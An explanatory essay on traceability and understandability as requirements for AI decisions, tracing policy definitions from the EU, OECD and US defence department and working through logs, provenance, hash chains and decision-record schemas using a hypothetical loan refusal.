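# Traceability and Understandability as Requirements for AI Decisions: Definitions, Methods and Measurement

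## Two requirements for automated decisions and where they come from

Lawmakers, standards bodies and the writers of ethics codes require decisions that organisations make with artificial intelligence (AI) to be traceable and understandable. Roughly, a decision is traceable if someone can establish afterwards what produced it, and understandable if the people concerned can grasp why it came out as it did. The two terms often appear together in policy documents, and sometimes one is used to cover both.

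In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a lender for a loan of 8,000 euros. A computer program estimates a 12 percent chance that she will fail to repay. The lender refuses anyone above 10 percent, so the word "refuse" appears on an employee's screen. The employee looks over the file for half a minute and confirms the refusal, and the applicant gets a letter.

When a lender refuses an application, traceability concerns what produced the refusal, and understandability concerns whether the applicant, the employee and the regulator who supervises the lender can understand it. Evidence is enough to establish what produced the refusal. Whether someone understands it also depends on the person, since an account that satisfies the regulator may mean nothing to the applicant.

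### The parts of a decision

The program that produced the 12 percent is a model, a mathematical procedure that a computer has worked out from examples. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the steps by hand. The examples are the model's training data, in this case records of past borrowers and whether they repaid. The information the model receives about an applicant (income, debts, years at the same address) is its input, and the 12 percent is its output. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, similarly defines an AI system as one that works out from its input how to produce an output, which may be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content.

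The applicant was refused because the model estimated a 12 percent risk and somebody at the lender had set the threshold at 10 percent. With a threshold of 15 percent, the same model and input would have led to a loan. The decision process therefore consists of everything that leads to the outcome: data, model, rules, software steps and human acts. A perfect account of how the model reached 12 percent would still leave out who chose the threshold and whether the employee was free to overrule it.

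The decision may leave behind a log and an explanation. A log is an automatic, time-ordered record of events in a running system. The lender's log might show that the model returned a score at 14:02 and that the employee clicked "confirm" at 14:03. An explanation is an account that one person gives another so that they understand. The applicant may find an explanation in the letter she receives, but almost certainly not in the log.

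Newer systems take more steps to reach a decision. A language model learns from very large amounts of text to produce text. An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The lender could have an agent that fetches bank statements, pulls out the income figure, runs the scoring model and drafts the letter. If the agent misreads a statement at the second step, the scoring model will run correctly but on the wrong income figure.

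### The European guidelines

Both requirements entered European policy through the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of advisers. The group released its first draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. The final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists seven key requirements. The group divided the fourth, transparency, into traceability, explainability and communication. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, a page from an EU-funded research project, reproduces the wording.

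Under this scheme's traceability requirement, an organisation should document the system's decisions and the datasets and processes that produce them, including how people gathered and labelled the data and which algorithms they used. The group wanted these records so that people could find out why a decision was wrong and prevent future mistakes.

Explainability covers the system's technical workings and the human decisions around it, such as where to use it. People whose lives a system seriously affects should be able to ask how it reached its decision and get a timely answer suited to the expertise of whoever is asking, such as a layperson, regulator or researcher. The group also wanted organisations to explain how far the system shapes their decisions and why they deployed it. The lender should therefore also explain the threshold and the employee's role.

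Communication means telling people that they are dealing with a machine and informing them of its accuracy and limits. It is separate from both requirements, since the applicant could know that a model scored her and how often it errs without knowing why she was refused.

The headings separate explainability from traceability more clearly than the text under them does. Under explainability, the expert group asked that a system's decisions "can be understood and traced by human beings". Under traceability, it spoke of identifying the reasons for an error, which sounds much like explaining it. In its summary, the European Commission says that traceability mechanisms help with transparency. The expert group never wrote that good records make an organisation's decisions understandable, though a reader could easily conclude this from the overlap.

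### The American defence principle

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense went further and put both ideas under one word, "Traceable". This is the third of the five principles in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). It commits the department to developing and deploying AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology and of the ways in which people develop and operate it, "including with transparent and auditable methodologies", data sources and documentation.

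Without its heading, this principle would seem to be about understanding, since documentation comes in only at the end. It requires staff to understand the technology and its methods in general, but it doesn't clearly require that anyone be able to establish what produced a particular output. If the lender adopted the principle word for word, it could train every employee in how credit scoring works, keep excellent manuals and call itself traceable, with no record of which version of the model scored the woman's application or what income figure went in. A generous reader could take the word "auditable" to require such a record, but another reader might not, so two suppliers could build quite different systems and both claim to comply.

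The department took its principles from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers that spent 15 months on them. The board's *AI Principles*, a supporting document to its recommendations of October 2019, states that the department's engineering should be advanced enough that "technical experts" have the appropriate understanding. The department changed "technical experts" to "relevant personnel".

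The adopted wording widens the requirement, and the board had supplied the argument for doing so. Elsewhere in the same document, it wrote that commanders, operators and legal advisers all need an appropriate understanding of the technologies under their authority. It compared a commander's responsibility with consent, which counts only if it is voluntary, intentional and informed. A commander who doesn't know how a system behaves isn't informed. The adopted wording therefore fits the board's reasoning better than the board's own sentence did, but it is also vaguer. An inspector can find and question technical experts, whereas the adopted wording requires someone to decide first who is "relevant" and what an appropriate understanding is for a pilot compared with an engineer.

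A smaller change may matter as much. The board's version lists methodologies, data sources and documentation among the things experts are to understand. The department introduced the list with "including with", which makes them sound like the means by which staff come to understand.

Although the principle is about understanding, the board's practical advice is nearly all about records. During development, it wanted the right people in the department to have the design documents and data sources. It also recommended datasheets, which are standard forms on which the makers of a dataset note how they collected, cleaned and labelled it and what it is suitable for. After deployment, it suggested reviews after each operation and logs of who had access to a system and why they used it. The board noted that reviews need stored data, which small devices in the field have little room for. Some systems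 also keep learning from new data, and nobody can trace all of it. For these, the board proposed feeding in hypothetical cases at intervals and keeping the results as a history of the system's behaviour. The board discussed explainable AI, meaning systems that can give the logic behind a recommendation, under a separate heading, "Reliable".

Neither version addresses the person affected by a decision. That is unsurprising for combat, but the principles also cover the department's offices, where a case the Defense Innovation Board discussed under "Equitable" shows the gap. In 2016 a judge ruled against Idaho's use of an automated tool to allocate benefits to adults with developmental disabilities. The state had not shown recipients the formula, and an examination of the tool found flawed data and statistical errors. The board added that the tool may have been a plain formula rather than AI,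 but the difference hardly matters to a recipient whose benefits are at stake.

The board explained in a footnote that it chose the word "traceable" to align with the OECD's principles, which the United States and 42 other countries had approved in May 2019. The OECD's current text, however, covers traceability and understandability in separate principles. Those who deploy or operate AI should ensure that datasets, processes and decisions are traceable, so that people can analyse the system's outputs and respond to inquiries. Under a separate principle, they should also provide plain information that enables those affected to understand an output, and to challenge it if it harms them.

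The earlier OECD text, summarised in JD Supra's *AI Watch*, put traceability under robustness, security and safety. The May 2024 revision moved it to accountability. An engineer looking for a fault and an investigator working out who was responsible both need records, but only the investigator needs to know which employee confirmed the decision.

Ten months after the defence principles, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) used "traceable" in a different sense. The order applies to civilian agencies but not to the Defense Department. Its "Understandable" principle concerns the operations and outcomes of AI applications, while its "Responsible and traceable" principle concerns clear human roles and documentation that includes the relevant inputs and outputs of particular applications.

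CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in *A Common Language for Responsible AI* that the five defence principles were not enough to guide building or buying systems, and that engineers, managers and operators needed standard definitions. It advised the department to borrow most of these from the US standards agency NIST, but to keep "responsible" and "traceable" as terms unique to its mission. The exception for "traceable" looks mistaken, because the board had borrowed the word from an international text and the civilian order used it too. Only the meaning was the department's own, which seems a better reason to split the term than to keep it.

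It is unclear how much force the principle still has. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, keeps the 2020 announcement in a historical collection with a warning that parts may be outdated. Defense One (2026) reported in January that a new Pentagon AI strategy includes "responsible AI" among the "blockers" it aims to eliminate.

### From principle to requirement

All these texts state principles. To turn a principle into a requirement, a text has to specify what people must be able to trace or understand, who must be able to do it, and a test that an organisation could fail. The texts specify the first two unevenly, and mostly offer a qualifier instead of a test.

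| Text | Object | Beneficiary | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, expert group's guidelines | Datasets, processes and decisions; human choices around the system | Layperson, regulator, researcher | "best possible standard"; "suitable explanation" |
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | Technology, development, methods | Technical experts | "appropriate" |
| Department of Defense, 2020 | The same | Relevant personnel | "appropriate" |
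| Trump administration, 2020 | Operations and outcomes; inputs and outputs of particular applications | Subject matter experts, users, others | "sufficiently"; "to the extent practicable" |
| OECD, current text | Datasets, processes, decisions; the output | Those affected; those who make inquiries | "where feasible and useful" |

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, a philosophical paper on explicability, argues that the result of a process calls for explanation, and that ethics codes are wrong to demand it of the process itself. We don't expect people to be able to explain every decision they make, only those that call for reasons. The paper argues that we should settle which decisions those are before asking whether a machine's decisions can be explained. This is persuasive for understandability, since a refused loan calls for reasons and a message in the spam folder usually doesn't.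 The argument applies less well to traceability. A lender can write an explanation after an applicant complains, but it may not be able to recover the input and the model version if it didn't save them at the time. Someone therefore has to choose which decisions to record before knowing which ones people will contest.

The lack of a test is the more serious gap. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) noted that stakeholders had welcomed the practical nature of the expert group's guidelines. The guidelines came with a checklist, which the group revised after a trial and published in final form in July 2020, but developers and users of AI systems use it to assess themselves. The American order for civilian agencies was stricter. It required agencies to list their uses of AI and to plan to correct or retire any use inconsistent with the order.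 But it gave no measure of "sufficiently understandable", and it expressly created no right that a citizen could enforce in court. Statutes such as US credit law and the EU's AI Act impose firmer duties.

To test traceability, an auditor might draw fifty of the lender's refusals at random from the past two years. For each refusal, the lender must produce the input, the model version, the threshold in force that day and the name of the employee who confirmed it. The lender fails if any item is missing. A test of understandability might require that nine in ten refused applicants can read their letter and then pick out from a list the factor that counted most against them. These figures are invented, and a regulator might well want a larger sample or a harder question.

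## What it means for a decision to be traceable

An auditor who samples fifty refusals and checks them for four items is already assuming a definition of traceability. The test does not cover the records of past borrowers used to train the model, the source of the income figure or the reason for the 10 percent threshold. Standards bodies and researchers differ on how much traceability should cover.

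The term "traceability" is older than software. Thylstrup, Archer and Ravn (2022), in *Traceability*, cite a late nineteenth-century law journal on the doctrine of following trust money, which lets the rightful owner claim money that a trustee has passed on if someone can show where it went. According to Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, computing took the term from logistics, where it meant tracking everything that happens to goods during production.

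### Definitions in standards and research

The most general definition is in ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international standard on how organisations develop and maintain software. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes the 2026 edition, which defines traceability as the "degree to which a relationship can be established" between two or more entities, especially when one comes before the other. Traceability is therefore a matter of degree, and it holds between entities such as a requirement and the test that checks it. The standard does not specify which entities must be linked. A lender could link every requirement for its software to a test and still be unable to link any loan refusal to the input behind it.

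An older technical report on configuration management, which Azarang also quotes, links traceability more closely to purpose. It defines traceability as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". Under this definition, the lender would have to show why the threshold, as one such element, is there.

The US standards agency NIST has a security control, SA-8(22), which requires that security-relevant actions be traceable to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". If the lender's AI agent reads bank statements through a shared account, the trail must lead to the employee or department that set the agent to work, not just to the account. It needn't include what the agent found in the statements.

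In *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll (2021) examined how AI principles and other policy documents around the world use the word "traceability", and identified what they require of software. On this account, traceability means establishing how a system worked, and how and for what purpose its makers created it, in a way that explains its behaviour. The emphasis on purpose fits Kroll's argument in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that people build systems for a purpose, and that others can scrutinise their judgement that a system is fit for it. The lender would need to show why it thought a model trained on its past borrowers suited this applicant.

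Kroll's definition includes understanding in traceability, as the European expert group's text did. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treats traceability and comprehensibility as a single dimension, because both depend on an organisation knowing what its system does and being able to explain it. That may well be one competence, but a system can still have one property without the other. For example, a lender that trains its staff well but keeps no records may have staff who understand the system but cannot trace a particular decision.

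Provenance is information about where a piece of data or an output came from and what happened to it since. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019) proposes collecting this information across whole chains of systems. It argues that research on accountability had concentrated on the algorithm and neglected the data flowing between organisations, which people usually lose track of once it crosses a technical or organisational boundary. For example, a faulty sensor's reading may cause disruption several systems away without anyone connecting the two. Decision provenance covers the inputs to a decision, its nature and its effects further along the chain. For the refused applicant, it would include the company that supplied her income figure and any credit agency that the lender told about the refusal.

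*Decision Provenance* is mainly a proposal. Seven years later, *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) applied the idea to the social network's recommendation system. It noted that earlier work had specified what should be traceable but had not mapped where provenance breaks down in a working recommender on a very large platform.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) defines traceability more strictly, as the ability to list and verify all the ancestors and descendants of anything in the system. The ancestors include policy decisions, since changing a threshold can change which model goes into service even if the training data stays the same. Few organisations could meet this standard for a language model, which may descend from several other models and an enormous amount of text. The standard is therefore more useful as the top of a scale than as a minimum requirement.

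*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from the review of decisions rather than from data. It applies the term "reviewability" to the whole process, from the system's conception to the consequences of its decisions, and divides that process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. The lender would keep its reasons for buying a scoring model, an account of how the developers prepared the data and tested the model, the material behind each refusal, and a record of how it handled complaints. A reviewer examines how the organisation reached a decision without retaking it, much as courts do when they review public bodies.

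### A working definition

These definitions are similar enough to combine into one. Traceability is the degree to which someone can use evidence to link a past decision to the inputs, steps, versions, design choices and people that produced it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar definition, the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time.

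The definition has four parts: what is traced, what it is traced back to, who traces it and what evidence they use. A lender's claim that its decisions are traceable is vague until the lender specifies all four. For example, it might say that its internal auditors can link any refusal from the past two years to the input, model version, threshold and employee involved, using records that the software saved at the time. Readers can check that claim and also object that it leaves out the training data.

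People most often forget to specify who does the tracing. Thylstrup and colleagues report that powerful companies in mineral supply chains increasingly run private blockchains (shared ledgers designed to resist tampering), which further marginalise small-scale miners. The minerals may be highly traceable for the company that controls the ledger but much less so for the miners. Similarly, if only a lender's engineers can open the files on a refusal, they can trace the decision but the regulator can't.

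What someone traces can be the system or a single decision, and the two need different records.

| Part | How people built the system | One refusal |
|---|---|---|
| What someone traces | The scoring model now in service | The refusal that the employee confirmed at 14:03 |
| Back to what | Training data, tests, purpose, the choice of threshold | The applicant's input, the score, the model version, the threshold that day, the employee |
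| Who traces it | Developer, auditor, regulator | Complaints staff, auditor, regulator |
| On what evidence | Datasheets, code history, minutes of meetings | Records that the software saved when it ran |

An investigator would need the build records to find that the training data contained hardly any self-employed borrowers, and the records of the refusal to find that the agent misread this applicant's bank statement. The model version links the two sets of records by identifying which build records apply to the refusal.

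Policy texts often shift between the traceability of a system and the traceability of its decisions. Williams and colleagues quote the European expert group's definition of traceability as a capability to keep track of a system's "data, development and deployment processes", but in its guidelines the group also asks for documentation of the system's decisions.

### Logs, repetition and audits

Even a long log can fail to make a decision traceable. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries a database while the log records only that a query took place. Without the query's wording and the data it returned, nobody can reconstruct what the agent did. A decision can be traceable without any log, for instance if a loan committee signs minutes and attaches the application to them.

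*Traceability for Trustworthy AI* (Mora-Cantallops, Sánchez-Alonso and colleagues, 2021) defines three terms that computer scientists use for getting the same result again, following the Association for Computing Machinery's 2016 wording. Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result with the same set-up. Replicability means that a different team gets it with the original team's materials, and reproducibility means that a different team gets it with its own materials. The association swapped the names of the last two in 2020.

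All three can hold without traceability. Mora-Cantallops and colleagues give the example of a team that can rerun a model's training automatically, although nobody has written down how they obtained the data or why they judged the model suitable. That model is repeatable. If an outside consultancy runs the lender's code on the applicant's data and also gets 12 percent, the result is replicable. But if the lender had two versions in service that month, the consultancy hasn't established which one scored her. If the consultancy then builds its own model and again gets 12 percent, the estimate is reproducible and looks more credible, but the consultancy still hasn't learned how the lender arrived at it.

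A decision can also be traceable when the model's training can't be repeated exactly. Mora-Cantallops and colleagues point out that training can give different results even with the same code and software versions, because some steps are random. A lender that kept the model file could still trace the refusal to it, even if it could never train an identical model again.

*Model Cards Revisited* (2025), which examines the standard descriptions that developers publish with their models, defines traceability by whether developers ensure "documented and reproducible model development and predictions". On this definition, a lender's language model that words its letters differently each time might fail even if the lender had saved every letter. It is better to keep the documentation requirement and treat repetition as one way to check a trace. Investigators also use repetition to find which step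 of an agent's work changed the outcome.

An audit needs a rule to check against. Nian and colleagues define auditability as the ability to produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible. Suppose the lender requires an employee to open the file before confirming a refusal. Its records link each refusal to the input, the model, the threshold and the employee, but they have no field for whether the employee opened the file. The refusal is highly traceable, but an auditor cannot determine from these records whether the employee followed the rule. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant record, the result is undecidable rather than "complied" or "violated", however many other events the log contains. The fields a decision record needs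 therefore depend on the rules that people will want to check.

### From traceability to justification

Software engineers have recently begun to ask for more than traceability links. Azarang distinguishes justifiability from provenance, which concerns where a thing came from, and traceability, which concerns how things relate. A step is justifiable if the evidence available at the time warranted it. Checking provenance or traceability produces a description, whereas a justifiability check can fail and stop the step.

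Azarang sets four conditions on the promotion of an AI system, meaning its move from one environment to another, such as from testing into service. The deployed software package must be the one that was evaluated. Everything else that shapes the system's behaviour must also match, including the model version, its instructions and the tools it can use. The test results must come from that configuration, not an earlier one. Someone entitled to approve the promotion must have approved this configuration, and the approval and the evidence must have come in the right order.

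The proposal arose from a failure in a software pipeline that had a compulsory check and a full set of tests. The pipeline approved a release based on fourteen evidence records, all of which had an empty field for the system's identity, so nobody could tell from them which system they described. The pipeline's own checks missed the problem, but an outside tool found it.

Azarang's justifiability is a formal comparison of records, which is narrower than justification in the ordinary sense. Azarang says it doesn't establish whether an approver gave the matter any thought. A lender could satisfy all four conditions and still deploy a model that most people would consider unfair. To justify the refusal to the applicant, the lender would have to give good reasons for the model and the threshold, which comparing fingerprints or dates can't provide.

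### Hard cases

The lender has logged every input, score and click, but not which version of the model was running. Under the working definition, the refusal is partly traceable. If the lender knows when it changed versions, it can probably work out which one made the decision, though this inference is weaker evidence than an entry logged at the time.

Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 for building and releasing software and 27 for running models and agents. None of them recorded by default a content-addressed identity for the model version together with its instructions, tools and settings. Such an identity is a fingerprint computed from the contents, so it changes whenever they do. Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms instead recorded a version number, which can stay the same when what it refers to changes. On Vercel, for example, a team's routing rules can change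 which model answers without a new deployment.

The survey covers what vendors document, which may differ from what their software does, and Azarang expects the finding to become outdated as standards develop. The finding also matters less if the lender runs a fixed scoring model of its own and keeps everything that affects it in one package, because an ordinary fingerprint of that package is then enough. A fingerprint like that isn't enough for the agent that reads bank statements, because its model and instructions can change separately.

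A decision can be replayed exactly even when nobody can justify it. Suppose a lender reruns the saved input through the saved model and gets 12 percent and a refusal every time. When the regulator asks why the threshold is 10 percent, the lender finds that a former employee chose the number and gave no reason. The refusal is traceable as far as that employee's choice, and the trace shows that a reason is missing.

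A decision can be traceable even if the reason for it is bad. Thylstrup and colleagues describe sustainability standards for tea that forbid growing crops, even for household use, within a certain distance of a river, although many smallholders rely on that land for food. Auditors who worked on paper could overlook minor breaches. Digital records made this nearly impossible, and farmers can lose a valuable certificate as a result. The companies defend such decisions by saying that the data and the rules are objective. An affected farmer may be able to trace the decision and still reject the rule. Adding justification to the definition of traceability would obscure the fact that the disagreement is about the rule.

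Suppose a lender refuses a loan using an income figure it bought from a data company. The lender recorded when the figure arrived, but the data company has deleted whatever it used to calculate the figure. The refusal can be traced back to the figure's arrival from the data company but no further, and a sensible auditor would report where the trace stops instead of giving a simple pass or fail. The auditor could also trace the missing records to whoever at the lender signed a contract that didn't require the supplier to keep them.

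Singh and colleagues suggest such a contract as one remedy, and Cobbe and colleagues would require suppliers to provide information. Some suppliers will object that their methods are secret. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* therefore proposes lineage attestations, which are signed statements about what a product depends on that a machine can verify without seeing the confidential details. These measures do not help an applicant whose data is already gone.

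A record written after a decision can be legitimate if it rests on evidence from the time of the decision. Suppose a lender refuses a loan application in January, the applicant complains in March, and an employee then writes in the file that the applicant's debts were too high. The note may be true, but by itself it is only the employee's account of the decision, and the employee now has an interest in the outcome. If the employee instead reruns the January model on the January input and dates the result March, the new record is legitimate because it rests on the original evidence.

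The auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the January material. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels:

- At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without detection.
- In an append-only record, people can add entries but can't delete or reorder them.
- In a hash-chained record, each entry is tied by a fingerprint to the ones around it, so that changing one breaks the links that follow.
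- In a signed record, an outsider can verify the entries without relying on the lender's system.

A signature protects what someone wrote in a record, but it doesn't make a false entry true. An incomplete record can also mislead, as Cobbe and colleagues warn, however well the lender guards it.

### The argument from traceability to accountability

Policy documents usually want traceability for the sake of accountability. The argument behind this runs roughly as follows:

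1. Holding someone accountable for a decision means being able to make them explain and justify it, and to judge their answer.
2. Nobody can give a true explanation of a decision without knowing what caused it.
3. People can establish the causes of an automated decision afterwards only from evidence that links it to what produced it.
4. Traceability is the degree to which they can do this.
5. Accountability for automated decisions therefore requires traceability.

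The first premise follows the political scientist Mark Bovens. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) sets out his definition of accountability, along with several others, condition by condition. For Bovens, an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the public. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In Staffan Lindberg's rival definition, the party owed the account has the right to demand it and to impose a sanction if the actor doesn't provide it. Lindberg distinguishes this from a sanction for the conduct itself.

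Kacianka and Pretschner support the second premise. They regard causality as the one element common to all definitions of accountability, and stress that this means the cause of the particular event. Knowing that texting while driving makes crashes more likely isn't enough to establish whether Alice's texting caused this crash. Likewise, the lender may know that its agent misreads one statement in two hundred, but the applicant needs to know whether it misread hers.

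The conclusion still claims slightly too much. As Singh and colleagues note, organisations can be answerable for people and machines under their control, and a law could make the lender pay for every wrongful refusal without anyone establishing the cause. Under Lindberg's definition, a lender that kept no records could face a sanction because it can't give an account. A lender can therefore face consequences without a trace of the decision, but a trace is still needed to fix whatever went wrong and, except perhaps in the simplest cases, to give a true account of the decision.

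The serious objection is to the converse, that somebody is accountable for any traceable decision. A trace can identify a cause without identifying anyone who must answer for it. Suppose the lender traces the refusal to its agent reading 4,100 euros as 1,400. The agent can't be called before a regulator, but the lender could follow the principle in SA-8(22) and extend the trace to the person on whose behalf the agent acted. Nian and colleagues show that this link is easily lost when one agent passes a task to another and the log includes the second agent's action but not that the first agent initiated it.

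Even a complete chain may end at a person who is responsible in name only. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) distinguishes authority, the formal right to make a decision, from capacity, the ability to reconstruct its inputs, steps and likely failures in the time available. A responsibility vacuum exists when nobody has both. It arises when decisions arrive much faster than people can check them. If an employee can properly review 20 files a day and receives 400, confirming a refusal becomes a formality. Nobody can tell this from the records, because the system stores the same approval whether the employee studied the file or clicked without reading it.

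Romanchuk and Bondar write about the approval of computer code, and they argue from assumptions and schematic examples without measuring any workplace. They leave open how fast is too fast and admit that the limit varies. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it applies readily to the lender's employee, who spent half a minute on the file. They propose redesigning the decisions or making someone responsible for a whole batch or system. At the lender, that person could be the manager who decided that one employee should handle 400 files.

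With the right records, a regulator could trace the refusal to that manager too, but the trace alone would not oblige the manager to answer for it. In *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020), Kroll argues that accountability ultimately requires relationships of answerability that serve the people a system affects. A trace can at most show that such a relationship is missing, and the lender, a legislature or a court has to create it.

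## What a decision record must contain and how it is tested

A regulator can trace a refused application back to a manager only if somebody set up the right records before the application arrived. Engineers have established ways to link evidence and protect it from changes, but they have given less attention to what a record of one decision must contain for a stranger to use it. The most detailed answer to that question dates from November 2026.

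### Provenance as a diagram

The best-known format for provenance is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium recommended in 2013. Mora-Cantallops and colleagues describe its three core types. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a figure or a letter. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears responsibility, so the term is broader here than in "AI agent". PROV also has standard relations, such as an activity using an entity or one entity deriving from another.

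The loan refusal involves five activities. In this version of the case, the lender's AI agent misread the applicant's monthly income of 4,100 euros as 1,400.

| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it produced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the bank statement | Bank statement | Income figure (1,400 euros) | AI agent |
| Scoring | Application, income figure, model file | Score (12 percent) | Scoring software |
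| Comparing | Score, threshold (10 percent) | Recommendation ("refuse") | Scoring software |
| Confirming | Recommendation, applicant's file | Refusal | Employee |
| Writing to the applicant | Refusal | Letter | AI agent |

An investigator reads this record from the bottom up, tracing the letter to the refusal, the refusal to the recommendation, the recommendation to the score, and the score to the income figure. The investigator then opens the bank statement behind that figure, sees 4,100, and finds the error. To learn whether the error changed the outcome, the investigator has to rerun the decision with the correct figure.

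PROV defines how to write a record but doesn't set how much detail it must contain, so a lender could comply fully with a diagram of one activity called "deciding". Solozobov (2026) points out in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* that PROV also has no class for the motives behind a course of action. The diagram could show that a former employee set the threshold at 10 percent, but PROV has no standard place to record why. The diagram would also show the scoring model as a single activity, without its internal workings.

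In 2021 Mora-Cantallops and colleagues proposed a minimum content for such descriptions. Developers should describe the data, how they obtained it and every processing step, including the exact release of each software library, because the same method can produce a different model under another release. They should also record the action that a model's output immediately triggers and the threshold for triggering it. These requirements do not cover the whole decision process. At the lender, the description would include the word "refuse" on the screen but not the employee's click.

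The group also reviewed about a dozen tools for making research repeatable. The better ones captured the code, data and software environment well, but most did little to record the researchers' reasons for their choices. Two were already out of date: nobody had maintained VisTrails since 2016, and the latest version of Sumatra was from 2015. A lender that has to answer complaints years later should probably avoid any format that only one program can open.

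### Versions and hash chains

A record has to identify the version of the scoring model and the versions of other parts of the system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* recommends versioning the training data, the instructions a language model receives, the documents it can search, the tools it can call and its safety rules. Every change goes into one log, with identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment concerned. The log also records approvals and exemptions, who granted them and why.

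The paper gives a hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators filter the log for that chatbot around the date of the conversation. They find which model and instructions were in use, who had approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency change. They don't have to piece these facts together from old emails, but they still have to study other records and interview staff to learn why this customer got bad advice.

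A hash chain protects a log like this against later changes. The paper's demonstration software uses a common method called SHA-256 and calculates each fingerprint, or hash, from the new entry together with the previous hash:

hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(contents of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed word in place of the missing hash. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every hash in order and looks for the first mismatch. If someone at the lender changes a score from 12 to 16 percent, the hash stored with that entry no longer matches. If they replace that hash too, the next entry's hash no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

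Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate the entire chain, or delete the newest entries, and leave a chain that still verifies. An outsider therefore needs to hold a copy of a recent hash. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) also notes that without such a checkpoint, a chain that verifies may have been rewritten.

### Schemas for single decisions

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a record must or may have. Solozobov looked at more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions and found none that covered the model, the rules, the links to other systems and the human oversight together. The proposed Decision Event Schema has six groups of fields to do this:

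- the inputs and what triggered the decision
- the model or rules applied, and the output
- the other systems that contributed to the decision or will use it
- signs of quality, such as the model's confidence and missing data
- any human override, with the person's role and reasons
- the time, the sequence number and the hash chain

Only ten fields are compulsory for every decision. They include an identifier, the output, the time and whether a human overrode the system, but not the inputs, the model version or the threshold. A lender that kept only these ten would fail the fifty-refusal audit on nearly every item. Solozobov intends this lightest level for routine decisions and adds fields for risky ones.

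The schema is awkward for recording the employee's half-minute check. If the employee agrees with the software, the override field is "false", and the schema then doesn't allow an override time. The lender could instead log the confirmation as a separate human decision, for which the schema always requires the person and the reason. That would be better, although the employee could still enter the same reason 400 times a day.

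A record that is sufficient to replay a decision may still lack what an investigator needs to judge it, as with the lender's unexplained threshold. In an example from Solozobov's *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), a payment scores 0.72 for fraud risk and goes through because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the record should show why 0.75 seemed sensible for that kind of payment.

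According to the same analysis, a system of fixed rules supplies five of the schema's six groups almost automatically, while a learned model supplies far less. Solozobov concludes that AI agents do not fully supply any of the groups, because they split a decision among several agents and outside services. This judgement is based on how such systems are designed, not on measurements of them.

### Four uses and ten questions

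These methods mostly start from what a system can store. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, starts from the reader. Someone who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to do four things:

- explain why the decision came out as it did
- bound it, meaning tell what others may rely on it for
- re-derive it, or see exactly why that isn't possible
- challenge it

The record must also be true. Brandes calls a record that meets all these conditions "sufficient", a term adapted from administrative law, where courts review a public body's decision on the reasons the body gave at the time.

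Brandes uses a removal test to arrive at ten questions. A question stays if a reader cannot do all four things with a record that answers only the other nine. The answers below are for the lender.

| Question | Needed to | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The scoring software proposed a refusal |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound | The employee was free to overrule the threshold |
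| What material did the decider use? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Application, income figure, score |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The employee, by name |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Refuse above 10 percent; the score was 12 |
| What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | All four | This application only; she may reapply at any time |
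| What does the result not establish? | Bound | That other lenders should refuse her |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | Bound, challenge | The income figure is correct |
| Can someone re-derive it, and which parts can't they repeat? | Re-derive | The score can be recalculated; the employee's judgement can't |
| On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Challenge | Wrong data or a misapplied rule; the complaints team |

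The question of what a result doesn't establish is the least familiar and perhaps the most useful, because people tend to read a status too broadly. A credit agency that sees "refused" may conclude that the applicant can't repay, when the lender established only that her score was above its own threshold.

The question of why the matter was unsettled also limits when a record is needed. Brandes thinks an ordinary log is enough when an agreed rule settles a case mechanically. A lender might argue that the loan refusal qualifies because 12 is more than 10, so there was nothing to decide. Brandes treats a similar case, a fixed rule that flags changes to registered clinical trials, as unsettled because people can dispute the choice of rule and its exceptions need judgement. The loan refusal looks unsettled for the same reasons, but a lender that wants to keep fewer records could exploit the exemption.

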